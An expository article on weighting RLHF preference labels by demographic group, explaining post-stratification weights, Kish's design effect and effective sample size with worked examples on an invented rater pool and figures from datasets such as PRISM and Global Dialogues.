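# Design effect and effective sample size when preference labels are weighted by demographic group

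## Why preference labels are weighted by demographic group

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. The raters who give these judgements seldom have the same mix of ages, countries, religions and levels of education as the population that the model will serve. Survey statisticians have long corrected skewed samples by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups and less to answers from over-represented ones, so that each group's share of the total weight matches its share of the population. However, a weighted average of 1,000 answers usually varies more from one sample to the next than a plain average of 1,000 answers from a random sample, as though fewer people had answered. The design effect measures this loss of precision as the ratio of the two variances.

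### Preference labels and reward models

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a rater judged better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between paid participants and 21 language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

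Many preference labels can't be checked against a fact. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would want a secular one. On prompts like this, who does the rating matters a good deal.

A reward model turns preference labels into scores. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Developers often build one from a pretrained language model by removing its last layer and adding a layer that outputs one number. To fit the scores to the labels they also need an assumption about how a difference in score translates into a choice, and the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

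P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of preferring one response over another equal the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so the labels provide information only about relative scores.

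Fitting means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, by maximising the average of log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, other response)) over all labels. Liu and colleagues point out that when the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Every label counts equally in the average, so a group that supplied 70% of the labels accounts for 70% of the terms, whatever its share of the population.

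### How rater pools differ from the population

Rater pools are typically convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to recruit. Of the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 22% were Filipino and 22% were Bangladeshi (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024, *Position*). Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a common source of paid labels, are younger and poorer than the US population.

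Efforts to recruit a wider pool of raters have narrowed the gap but not closed it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, but the sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated participants, and everyone in it spoke English. Even the British and American subsamples, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, were somewhat skewed relative to recent census figures. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked model responses. A third of them lived in the United States, and OpenAI acknowledged that requiring participants to read English had introduced selection bias. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset has 3,603 raters from five countries, of whom 2,215 form subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

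*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes diverse rater pools, which contain a wide range of the relevant differences, from representative ones, whose make-up roughly tracks the population's. Weighting is meant for pools that are diverse but not representative. It can't make up for a group that is missing altogether, such as people who speak no English in PRISM, because there are no labels from that group to weight.

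A skewed mix of participants biases the results only when the over-represented groups also answer differently from the rest. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe a health insurance survey that reaches people in doctors' waiting rooms. People there are more likely to be invited and also more likely to be insured, so the survey overstates coverage. Preference labels are biased in the same way when some characteristic affects both who signs up for rating work and which response they choose. There is reason to think this happens. Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of American participants, found which of the 21 models each sample's members rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. When a sample came from a single group, the chosen model tended to suit people outside the group less well. With samples of 100 white participants, the chosen models suited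 the population as a whole fairly well but left non-white participants worse off, which the overall average concealed.

### The post-stratification weight

Suppose that group h makes up a fraction W_h of the population and a fraction a_h of the raters. Its post-stratification weight is

w_h = W_h / a_h,

and every rater in the group receives it once the data are in. An over-represented group gets a weight below 1, an under-represented group a weight above 1.

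This example uses an invented pool of 1,000 raters to show the arithmetic. The population has three groups, A, B and C, and each rater gives one label on a single question. The last column is also invented.

| Group | Population share W_h | Raters n_h | Rater share a_h | Weight w_h | Prefer the first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 700 | 70% | 0.857 | 385 (55%) |
| B | 28% | 280 | 28% | 1 | 140 (50%) |
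| C | 12% | 20 | 2% | 6 | 4 (20%) |

Without weights, the first response gets 385 + 140 + 4 = 529 of 1,000 votes, or 52.9%. With weights, group A's 385 votes count as 330, group B's 140 are unchanged, and group C's 4 count as 24. The total falls to 494, or 49.4%, so the first response no longer has a majority.

For any set of groups, the weights make each group count in proportion to its share of the population. Group h contributes n_h of the n raters, each with weight w_h, so its total weight in the average is (n_h / n) × w_h = a_h × W_h / a_h = W_h. The weighted average is therefore the sum of the groups' own averages, each multiplied by its population share. The weights of all 1,000 raters add up to 1,000 (600 for A, 280 for B, 120 for C), so the weighted votes can still be read as votes out of 1,000.

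Weighting corrects the demographic mix while keeping every rater. Discarding raters could also correct it, but for 20 people to make up 12% of the panel, the panel could have at most 166 members, and the other 834 raters would have to be dropped. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, had the same problem with real data. They wanted a panel that matched the US population on seven characteristics to within a tenth of each target share, and the largest they could form from the 1,394 PRISM raters with usable labels had 145 members.

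Real raters usually answer many questions each (a median of 19 comparisons per person in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment), so the weight should be assigned to the person. Sana and colleagues divide each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons they supplied, so that a prolific rater does not count as several people. This complication does not arise in the invented pool as long as each rater gives one label per question.

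### What the weight assumes

Weighting makes the 20 raters from group C represent 12% of the population. This is reasonable only if the people in group C who took part resemble those who did not in how they would answer the question. Statisticians then call the data missing at random within groups, meaning that among people in the same group, taking part is unrelated to preference. Members of a group can still disagree with one another. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries and found wide disagreement about model responses within every country. That disagreement is a problem for weighting by country only if people with different views sign up at different rates.

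Mohadjer and Choudhry, in *Adjusting for Missing Data in Low-Income Surveys*, show that the bias in an unadjusted average equals the fraction of people who did not respond multiplied by the difference between the respondents' average and the nonrespondents'. That fraction might be a third in an ordinary survey, but it is close to 1 for a rater pool because almost nobody in the population rates model responses. The bias is therefore nearly as large as the difference itself. Even after weighting, each group's average is still off by nearly the full difference between its raters and its other members.

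Suppose the group C raters in the invented pool prefer the first response only 20% of the time because of who signs up for rating work, while 40% of group C as a whole would prefer it. Groups A and B are as in the table. The true population share is then 0.60 × 55% + 0.28 × 50% + 0.12 × 40% = 51.8%. The weighted estimate of 49.4% is 2.4 points too low, while the plain count of 52.9% is only 1.1 points too high. Weighting makes the estimate worse here because it multiplies the labels from a few unrepresentative group C raters by six.

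Nobody can check the assumption from the labels alone, because the people who didn't take part gave none. Mohadjer and Choudhry still recommend weighting, but warn that the assumption never holds perfectly and some unknown bias remains. The choice of groups can make the assumption more plausible. Eckman and colleagues argue that weights help only if they use characteristics related to both participation and the answers given. Weighting by a characteristic unrelated to the answers removes no bias and usually adds noise. Weighting also needs demographic data, which few preference datasets record, and some crowdworkers give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy.

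### Variance and standard error

Even if the assumption holds, the estimate will still miss the truth by some amount, because a different 1,000 raters would have given different answers. Variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance between the estimate and its mean over many imagined repetitions of the sampling. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is in the same units as the estimate.

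For one preference question the calculation is short. Code a label as 1 if the rater prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let θ be the share of the population that prefers it. A single label from a randomly chosen person has variance θ(1 − θ), which is never more than 0.25. The average of n independent labels has variance

θ(1 − θ) / n.

With θ at one half and 1,000 raters, the variance is 0.00025 and the standard error is 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points. About 95% of such samples would give an estimate within two standard errors, or 3.2 points, of θ. With 20 raters, the standard error would be 11.2 points. Because the standard error falls with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many raters.

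Adding raters does not reduce bias. With a million raters in the same mix as the invented pool, the plain count would still be near 52.9%, with very little sampling error, if the groups' shares stayed as in the table.

The formula assumes that every label counts equally, which is not true after weighting. If one rater in group C switches preference, the unweighted estimate moves by 0.1 points and the weighted estimate by 0.6. A switch in group A moves the weighted estimate by less than 0.09 points. Much of the weighted result therefore depends on the 20 raters in group C, and a different 20 could shift it noticeably. The weighted figure of 49.4% is well within one standard error of an even split, so it does not justify claiming that a majority prefers the second response.

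### What one may want to estimate

How much the extra noise matters depends on the quantity being estimated. The population's preference on a question is θ = Σ_h W_h θ_h, where W_h is group h's share of the population and θ_h is the fraction of that group that prefers the first response. Post-stratification weights are designed to estimate this quantity. They remove the bias due to the pool's demographic mix but increase the variance.

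Weighting does not change the estimated preference within a single group. All 20 raters in group C have a weight of 6, which cancels when averaging over that group alone, so 4 out of 20 is 20% with or without it. The precision of that estimate depends only on those 20 raters, not on the other 980.

Reward model parameters are a less familiar target for survey methods. Eckman and colleagues observe that people who collect labels usually want a model that predicts judgements on prompts nobody has rated, rather than an estimate of what share of the public prefers a given response. For this purpose, it matters more that the full set of labels represents the population's views than that the labels on each item do. A reward model shares its parameters across prompts, so a heavily weighted rater affects the scores of responses that rater never saw.

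If all the groups had the same underlying scores, weighting would change only the noise in the fitted scores, not the values they estimate. When the groups differ, no single set of scores suits them all, and the weights determine how the fitted scores compromise between them. For the question in the table, a Bradley–Terry reward model that can give each response its own score puts the first response ahead by ln(0.529 / 0.471) = 0.12 when fitted to the plain count, but behind by 0.02 when fitted to the weighted count.

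Training commonly uses the weights in one of two ways. The first is to multiply each label's term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, by the weight of the rater who gave it, as Sana and colleagues do. The second is to copy labels from under-represented groups until the groups are in the right proportions. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) do this after rescaling the weights and rounding them to whole numbers.

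## Kish's design effect and the effective number of raters

The design effect is the variance of an estimate under the actual sample and weights, divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of raters by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. In *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, Zipf and Valliant (2025) give the example of a sample of 1,000 people with a design effect of 1.25, which is as precise as a simple random sample of 800.

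Each estimate from a dataset has its own design effect. For one US health survey, Zipf and Valliant report a design effect of about 2 for the average body mass index and about 21 for the total body mass index. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a formula that uses only the weights to calculate the design effect for an average, such as the share of people who prefer the first of two responses.

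### The variance of a weighted average

Suppose rater i has weight w_i and gives the label y_i, coded 1 or 0. The weighted average is

θ̂ = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i,

where both sums run over all n raters. Its variance is easy to work out if the weights are fixed numbers, the labels are independent of one another, and every label has the same variance σ². Multiplying a label by w_i multiplies its variance by w_i², and the variances of independent terms add up, so the numerator has variance σ² Σ w_i². Dividing by the constant Σ w_i divides the variance by the square of that constant:

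Var(θ̂) = σ² Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)².

The average of a simple random sample of m people has variance σ² / m. The two variances are equal when m is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The label variance σ² cancels, so the effective sample size depends only on the weights. For example, four raters with weights 1, 1, 1 and 3 have an effective sample size of 6² / 12 = 3.

Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change the effective sample size, because the numerator and the denominator both grow by the square of that constant. In the invented pool, the weights for groups A, B and C are 6/7, 1 and 6. Multiplying by 7 turns them into 6, 7 and 42, so instead of weighting the labels, a developer could copy each one that many times and get a file of 7,000 rows with exactly the right demographic mix. The effective sample size would be the same as before copying. Putting n = 7,000 into the unweighted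 formula θ(1 − θ) / n would therefore give a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, less than a third of the correct figure.

The design effect is n divided by n_eff. Dividing the top and bottom by n² gives a more familiar form:

design effect = n Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)² = (mean of w²) / (mean of w)² = 1 + CV².

The last step holds because the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, which is their standard deviation (with n as the divisor) divided by their mean. When all the weights are equal, CV is zero and the design effect is 1.

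Unequal weights can only reduce the effective sample size under these assumptions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (Σ u_i v_i)² ≤ Σ u_i² × Σ v_i² for any two lists of numbers. Taking u_i = w_i and v_i = 1 gives

(Σ w_i)² ≤ n Σ w_i²,

and dividing both sides by Σ w_i² gives n_eff ≤ n. The two are equal only if every rater has the same weight.

The largest weight, w_max, also sets a lower bound on n_eff. Because Σ w_i² is at most w_max × Σ w_i, n_eff is at least Σ w_i / w_max. For the invented pool, this bound is 1,000 / 6, or about 167, which nearly matches the 166 members of the largest balanced panel a developer could form by discarding raters. Weighting does at least as well as discarding because the raters a balanced panel would exclude still contribute some information.

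### Kish's assumptions

Kish introduced the design effect and the weighting formula in *Survey Sampling* (1965) and returned to the formula in a 1992 article on unequal selection probabilities. *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* (Little and Vartivarian, 2005) reports that the 1992 article expresses the proportional increase in variance as L = CV², assuming the observations have roughly constant variance. According to *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* (Henry and Valliant, 2015), Kish's original derivation covers weights that vary for reasons other than statistical efficiency. A survey designer who deliberately samples more people from a group with highly variable answers also ends up with unequal weights, but those can make an estimate more precise.

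In 1987 Kish extended the formula to observations that come in clusters of similar people, but warned that his treatment "may be incomplete and imperfect". Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999) supplied a formal basis in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*. They assumed that all observations have the same variance and that those in the same cluster are correlated, then computed the ratio of the two variances directly. When there is no correlation within clusters, their result is the formula derived above.

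People weight preference labels because they expect the groups to answer differently, and for yes-or-no labels a different average usually means a different variance, which conflicts with the equal-variance assumption. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, notes that Kish's approximation rests on weights that are uncorrelated with the variable of interest, a case that Kish called "haphazard weighting". Little and Vartivarian still call the formula a good approximation when the grouping variable is only weakly associated with the answers, but they add that it measures only variance and so leaves out the reduction in bias from weighting.

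### The design effect by group

Post-stratification gives everyone in a group the same weight, which simplifies the formula. Group h contains n_h = n a_h raters, each with weight W_h / a_h. The weights of the whole pool add up to n, and the squared weights add up to

Σ_h n a_h × (W_h / a_h)² = n Σ_h W_h² / a_h.

Substituting these into the design effect gives

design effect = Σ_h W_h² / a_h.

The same formula can be derived from the variances of the groups. The weighted estimate is the sum of the group averages, each multiplied by its population share, W_h. An average of n_h labels has variance σ² / n_h, and multiplying the average by W_h multiplies its variance by W_h². Group h therefore adds W_h² σ² / n_h, or (σ² / n) × W_h² / a_h, to the variance of the estimate. Each term in the design effect is one group's contribution to that variance, divided by the variance under simple random sampling,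 σ² / n. Zipf and Valliant give a more general version in which each term also contains the ratio of the group's label variance to the population's, which is 1 when the variances are equal.

The table below gives the terms for the invented pool. The W_h column shows what each group would contribute if the pool matched the population, because W_h² / a_h equals W_h when a_h = W_h.

| Group | Raters | W_h | a_h | W_h² / a_h | Share of variance |
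|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.514 | 34% |
| B | 280 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.280 | 18% |
| C | 20 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.720 | 48% |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.514 | 100% |

The design effect is 1.514, so the effective number of raters is 1,000 / 1.514, or about 660. After weighting, the 1,000 raters are as informative about the population's preference as a simple random sample of about 660 people. The 20 raters in group C account for 48% of the variance of the weighted estimate.

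The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so it rises proportionally less than the design effect does. With preferences near an even split, the standard error rises from 1.58 to 1.95 percentage points, and the margin of two standard errors rises from 3.2 to 3.9 points. The weighting moved the estimate by 3.5 points, which is worth the added error if the assumption behind the weights holds.

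The sum also equals Σ_h W_h w_h, the average of the groups' weights with each group counted by its population share, which here is 1.514. A weight of 6 therefore adds little to the sum when it applies to a tiny part of the population, but a lot when it applies to 12% of it.

The design effect depends on the shares, not the number of raters. Ten thousand raters in the same mix would still have a design effect of 1.514, giving an effective sample size of about 6,600. Matching the precision of a simple random sample of 1,000 would take 1,514 raters in this mix, about 30 of them from group C. Recruiting only from groups A and B is much less useful. Group C's 20 raters contribute 0.12² σ² / 20 to the variance however many raters the other groups have, so the effective sample size can never exceed 20 / 0.12², or about 1,389.

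### Why under-representation costs more than over-representation

Compared with a pool that matches the population, this one has 100 more raters from group A and 100 fewer from group C, each 10% of the pool. The excess lowers group A's contribution to the design effect by 0.086, from 0.600 to 0.514, while the shortage raises group C's by 0.600, from 0.120 to 0.720.

This happens because the variance of a group's average is proportional to 1 / n_h. Going from 600 to 700 raters reduces that variance by a seventh. Going from 120 to 20 multiplies it by six, and the estimate still gives the group its full 12% share. Extra raters in a large group therefore do little to offset missing raters in a small one.

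A little algebra shows the cost of each mismatch separately. Because the population shares and the rater shares both add up to 1,

design effect = 1 + Σ_h (W_h − a_h)² / a_h.

The sum is a chi-squared distance between the two sets of shares. In the invented pool, the squared gap is 0.01 for both A and C. Dividing by the rater share gives 0.014 for A and 0.500 for C, so the same gap adds 35 times as much to the sum in the smaller group.

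*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) gives this asymmetry as its reason for reporting two numbers about a sample. The index is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps |W_h − a_h|. A surplus and a shortage of the same size count equally, so two samples can have the same index and very different design effects. The invented pool scores 0.90, and so would a pool with the error reversed (500 raters from A, 280 from B and 220 from C). The reversed pool's design effect would be only 1.065, so its 1,000 raters would count as 939, compared with 660 for the invented pool.

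The design effect rises steeply as the number of raters in a group approaches zero. In the following table, group B always has 280 raters, and group A makes up the rest of the 1,000.

| Raters in group C | Weight for group C | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 2 | 1.07 | 939 |
| 40 | 3 | 1.17 | 855 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.51 | 660 |
| 10 | 12 | 2.23 | 449 |
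| 5 | 24 | 3.66 | 273 |

The pool's effective size falls by about 6% if it has half as many group C raters as it should, and by 73% if it has a twenty-fourth as many. Hadfield and Konya describe the inflation as quadratic, so that doubling a group's weight quadruples its contribution. That is correct if the weight doubles because the group's population share doubles. If the weight doubles because the group has half as many raters, which is the usual concern with a rater pool, the contribution only doubles. Here it rises from 0.72 with 20 raters to 1.44 with ten.

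### The link to importance weighting

Machine learning researchers derived the same quantity through importance weighting, a method for training on data from one distribution, Q, when the model will be used on another, P. Each training example x gets the weight w(x) = P(x) / Q(x). If P is the mix of groups in the population and Q is the mix among raters, this is the post-stratification weight W_h / a_h.

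Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, began from the observation that the method sometimes fails in practice and asked when it can succeed. They showed that under Q the weights have mean 1 and second moment

E[w²] = Σ_x P(x)² / Q(x) = d₂(P‖Q),

where d₂ is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order 2, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. With groups in place of x, the sum is Σ_h W_h² / a_h, which is Kish's design effect. The variance of the weights is d₂ − 1, which corresponds to CV².

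The second moment then appears in a limit on how far a model's performance in training can differ from its performance on the target population. Take a model chosen before seeing the data, and a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 when a reward model scores the wrong response higher and 0 otherwise. Let m be the number of training examples and M the largest weight. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss on P ≤ weighted training loss + 2M ln(1/δ) / (3m) + √(2 d₂ ln(1/δ) / m).

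The square-root term is the larger of the two unless m is small or M is large, and the number of examples appears in it only as m / d₂, the effective sample size. With 1,000 labels, δ = 0.05 and the weights of the invented pool, the two added terms are 1.2 and 9.5 percentage points. They would be 0.2 and 7.7 for a pool that matched the population. These margins are much wider than the standard error because the inequality has to hold for any pattern of losses, so their increase over the matched pool is more informative than their size.

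A developer normally picks a model after seeing the labels. Cortes and colleagues account for the choice among a finite set of models by adding the logarithm of the number of candidates to ln(1/δ) in both terms. The ratio m / d₂ has the same role as before. A larger set of candidates requires more data to avoid overfitting, and unequal weights reduce the effective amount of data. The result applies to the error rate on pairs of responses, but not directly to the reward model's training loss, −log σ(z), because that loss can exceed 1.

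They also proved a lower bound on the error. Under certain conditions, there is a fixed positive probability that for some candidate the weighted training loss differs from the loss on P by at least √((d₂ − 1) / (4m)). This bound transfers less well to preference labels. The proof relies on a model that is wrong about every example, so its weighted training loss equals the average weight. In their setting, the number of examples from each part of the distribution is random, so the average weight varies around 1. Post-stratification uses the actual group counts, which makes the weights average exactly 1 and eliminates this error.

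An experiment in the same paper shows what can happen when the second moment is infinite. The target and training data each came from a pair of bell-shaped clusters, and only one cluster had the same centre in both. When the training clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the target's, the second moment was finite and the weighted method learned the task fairly quickly. At 0.3 times the width, the second moment was infinite and the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 examples, because a few points far from the centre received enormous weights and dominated the fit. Weights for a fixed set of demographic groups are finite as long as each group has at least one rater, but dividing the pool into ever finer groups can leave a single person with a very large weight.

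### Design effects in real surveys

Hadfield and Konya computed design effects for Global Dialogues, a survey of public attitudes to AI. Each wave recruits about 1,000 people online from 50 to 70 countries. They compared each of seven waves with the world population, using cells defined by country, gender and age. The design effect ranged from 2.46 to 3.85, and the effective sample size from 136 to 233. On average, a wave had 1,075 participants and an effective sample size of 189.

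Dividing 1,075 by the average design effect of 3.04 gives about 354, not 189. The remaining loss comes from a coverage factor. Hadfield and Konya calculate the design effect only over cells that appear both in the sample and in their population data. Participants in other cells have no population share to stand for, so they get no weight and drop out. If f is the fraction of participants who remain, then

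N_eff = N × f / design effect.

This is Kish's formula applied to the remaining N × f people. The averages imply that f was about 0.53, so nearly half the participants dropped out. The paper's figure for precision retained, 33.5% on average, is 1 divided by the design effect and doesn't account for these dropouts. With both losses included, the effective sample of 189 is 18% of 1,075.

Even an effective sample size of 189 overstates how much the survey reveals about the world, because it refers only to the part of the world's population that the survey reached. The population data contain 2,699 cells, so with about 1,000 participants, at least 60% of the cells must be empty. Hadfield and Konya rescale the population shares of the occupied cells to add up to 1, which removes everyone in the empty cells from the target population.

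The design effect can be large even without thousands of cells. When Hadfield and Konya used only country and urban or rural residence, which gives 449 cells, the average design effect rose to 11.41 and the effective sample size fell to about 96. Dividing the sample size of 1,075 by 11.41 gives 94, so coverage explains almost none of the reduction. The survey had reached very few rural people, who had to represent a large share of the world's population.

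Surveys that recruit at random start from a better position. The Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel recruits US adults from a random sample of postal addresses, then weights them to match census benchmarks for age, education, race and other characteristics. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) applied Kish's formula to the August 2024 wave and found that its 5,410 respondents gave an effective sample size of 3,993, a design effect of 1.35.

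| Survey | Participants | Design effect | Participants / design effect | Reported effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues, wave 2 (largest design effect) | 1,105 | 3.85 | 287 | 136 |
| Global Dialogues, wave 4 (smallest) | 1,050 | 2.46 | 427 | 233 |
| Global Dialogues, average of seven waves | 1,075 | 3.04 | 354 | 189 |
| Pew American Trends Panel, August 2024 | 5,410 | 1.35 | 3,993 | 3,993 |

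The contrast comes partly from recruitment and partly from the target. Pew's panel has to resemble one country, and its weights match a list of separate characteristics, not every combination of them. Coarser weighting usually produces a lower design effect, whether or not the sample is better. If groups A and C in the invented pool were merged, the combined group would make up 72% of both the population and the raters. Every weight would be 1 and the effective sample size would return to 1,000, but the estimate would go back to 52.9%.

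These figures come from opinion surveys, not from labels used to train a reward model. They roughly indicate how much weighting can reduce the effective sample size when a pool of about 1,000 people recruited online has to represent the world, or a random panel has to represent one country. Kalton, Brick and Lê warn in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* against automatically adopting one survey's design effect when planning another. A developer who has the raters' group counts and the population shares can calculate the design effect for their own pool from Σ_h W_h² / a_h.

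## When Kish's formula overstates or understates the loss

Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it gives a pool of raters the same design effect on every question. The true design effect also depends on how each group answers. It can be well below Kish's figure when the groups disagree with one another, and well above it when the most heavily weighted group is also the most divided. Collecting many labels from each rater causes a further loss, unrelated to the demographic weights.

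### The exact variance of a weighted share

Suppose each rater gives one label on a question. If θ_h is the fraction of group h that prefers the first response, the average of the group's n_h labels has variance θ_h(1 − θ_h) / n_h. The weighted estimate multiplies each of these averages by W_h and adds them up, so its variance is

Var(θ̂) = Σ_h W_h² θ_h(1 − θ_h) / n_h.

This is exact for a pool with those group counts, as long as the labels are independent. Dividing by θ(1 − θ) / n, the variance under simple random sampling, gives the true design effect:

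design effect = Σ_h (W_h² / a_h) × θ_h(1 − θ_h) / [θ(1 − θ)].

It is the general formula from Zipf and Valliant, written for yes-or-no labels. Kish's approximation sets the last ratio to 1 in every group.

The table below applies both formulas to the invented pool of 700, 280 and 20 raters. The top row uses the preference shares from the original example, and the other two use new ones. Kish's design effect is 1.51 in every row.

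| Share preferring the first response in A, B, C | Population share θ | True design effect | Effective sample size | True standard error | Standard error from Kish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 50%, 20% | 49.4% | 1.25 | 800 | 1.77 points | 1.95 points |
| 80%, 50%, 20% | 64.4% | 1.17 | 857 | 1.64 points | 1.86 points |
| 90%, 90%, 50% | 85.2% | 1.99 | 501 | 1.59 points | 1.38 points |

To see where the errors come from, split the variance of a label in the whole population into a part within groups and a part between them:

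θ(1 − θ) = Σ_h W_h θ_h(1 − θ_h) + Σ_h W_h (θ_h − θ)².

Let R² be the between-group fraction of the label variance. In a simple random sample, both the within-group and between-group parts add to the variance of the estimate, because the number of people drawn from each group varies by chance. Post-stratification fixes each group's share of the total weight, which removes the between-group part. If every group had the same label variance, the true design effect would be Kish's multiplied by 1 − R².

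With shares of 80%, 50% and 20%, R² is 19%, which lowers the design effect from 1.51 to 1.22. Labels in groups A and C also vary less than those in group B (a variance of 0.16 versus 0.25), and these two groups supply four-fifths of Kish's sum, which lowers the design effect further to 1.17.

With shares of 90%, 90% and 50%, R² is 13%, which on its own would lower the design effect to 1.31. Instead, the design effect rises to 1.99 because labels from group C have a variance of 0.25, while those from A and B have a variance of only 0.09. Most of the population agrees on this question, so a simple random sample would estimate the overall share precisely. The weighted pool has only 20 raters in group C, the one evenly split group, which accounts for 72% of the variance.

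A developer can estimate the true design effect by putting the observed shares into the formula, but the estimate is unreliable when a group has few raters. The 1.25 in the top row is based on 4 of 20 raters in group C preferring the first response. If the share in the whole population of group C were 40%, the design effect would be 1.48. If all 20 raters agreed, the formula would give group C a contribution of zero.

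A safer method replaces θ(1 − θ) with its largest possible value, 0.25. Multiplying 0.25 / n by Kish's design effect then gives an upper bound on the exact variance. For this pool, the resulting standard error is 1.95 points, whatever the groups prefer. Kish's formula understates the standard error in the bottom row only because it multiplies the design effect by the low variance of a lopsided question.

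### When weighting makes an estimate more precise

In Kish's formula, unequal weights always reduce the effective sample size, but under the exact variance they can increase it. Suppose the 1,000 raters were a simple random sample, and the groups preferred the first response at rates of 80%, 50% and 20%. One sample might contain 620 people from group A and another 580, which would shift the unweighted estimate. Weighting each sample to the population shares removes this source of variation and cuts the variance by about 19%, so the 1,000 raters become as informative as roughly 1,240 unweighted ones.

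Little and Vartivarian worked out when Kish's formula misstates the loss in surveys with nonresponse. They divided the sample into groups and assumed that answers had the same variance within every group. In their formula, the factor 1 + CV² multiplies only the variance within groups. People who apply Kish's rule normally multiply the variance of all the answers, which also includes the differences between groups. Little and Vartivarian's formula also has a second, smaller term for chance variation in the make-up of the original sample. This term nearly disappears when the weights come from census counts, as in post-stratification.

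They then simulated surveys with ten groups. The groups explained about 80%, 48% or none of the variance in the answers, and were strongly, moderately or weakly related to who responded. They drew 1,000 samples for each combination. The table shows some results for samples of 2,000 people with a 52% response rate. The errors are root mean squared errors, which include bias, in estimating an average whose true value was 26.4.

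| Groups related to responding | Variance in answers explained by groups | Error without weights | Error with weights | Weighted error predicted by Kish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly | 80% | 7.02 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Weakly | 80% | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Strongly | None | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weakly | None | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Kish's prediction was right when the groups were unrelated to the answers, but when the groups predicted the answers, it was too high by 43% in the top row and 29% in the second. Little and Vartivarian point out that weighting removes the most bias exactly when Kish's formula doesn't apply, which matters for the later choice of whether to weight at all.

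Little and Vartivarian's smaller samples had 400 people each. With a 70% response rate and groups strongly related to responding, the sparsest group had about two respondents on average. When the groups explained 80% of the variance, the weighted error was 1.13, close to the 1.19 from Kish's formula and well above the 0.89 from their own. Their formula leaves out terms that matter when groups are tiny, and they discarded more than a tenth of the samples because a group was empty. Part of the gain from groups that predict the answers therefore disappears when a group contains only a couple of people.

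Another simulation, in *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, used tax-return data from exempt organisations. The weights were adjusted so that each sample matched known totals for assets and revenue. Compared with the original sampling weights, this adjustment reduced the mean squared error for total liabilities by about 15%, and for total expenses, which closely follow revenue, by a factor of 35 or more. Kish's formula overestimated the design effect for both.

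These studies concern quantities such as expenditure, which the weighting variables can largely predict. Little and Vartivarian also assume that the variance within each group is the same, which rules out the case where Kish's formula gives too low a design effect. Yes-or-no labels violate that assumption whenever some groups are nearly unanimous and others are split.

### How much demographics explain

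For preference labels, the size of the overstatement depends on how much of the disagreement is between demographic groups. Even a large gap between groups can produce a small R². If half the population prefers the first response 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, the groups differ by 20 points, but group membership explains only 4% of the variance in labels. In the original example, R² is 5%, although groups A and C differ by 35 points.

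PRISM provides the most direct evidence because its participants scored competing responses to their own prompts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests how well models predict which of two responses a participant scored higher in conversations held out from training. A model with no information about the participant ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding demographics and experience with language models lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, evidently because the extra variables added more noise than information. This suggests that demographic differences in PRISM preferences are small or hard to learn, but does not show that there are none.

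Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated each PRISM rater's baseline score and how strongly the rater's scores rose with a reward model's. Raj then tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted either estimate. After correction for multiple tests, only gender did, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in baselines. That effect has little bearing on preference labels, because a rater who scores every response ten points higher still prefers the same ones.

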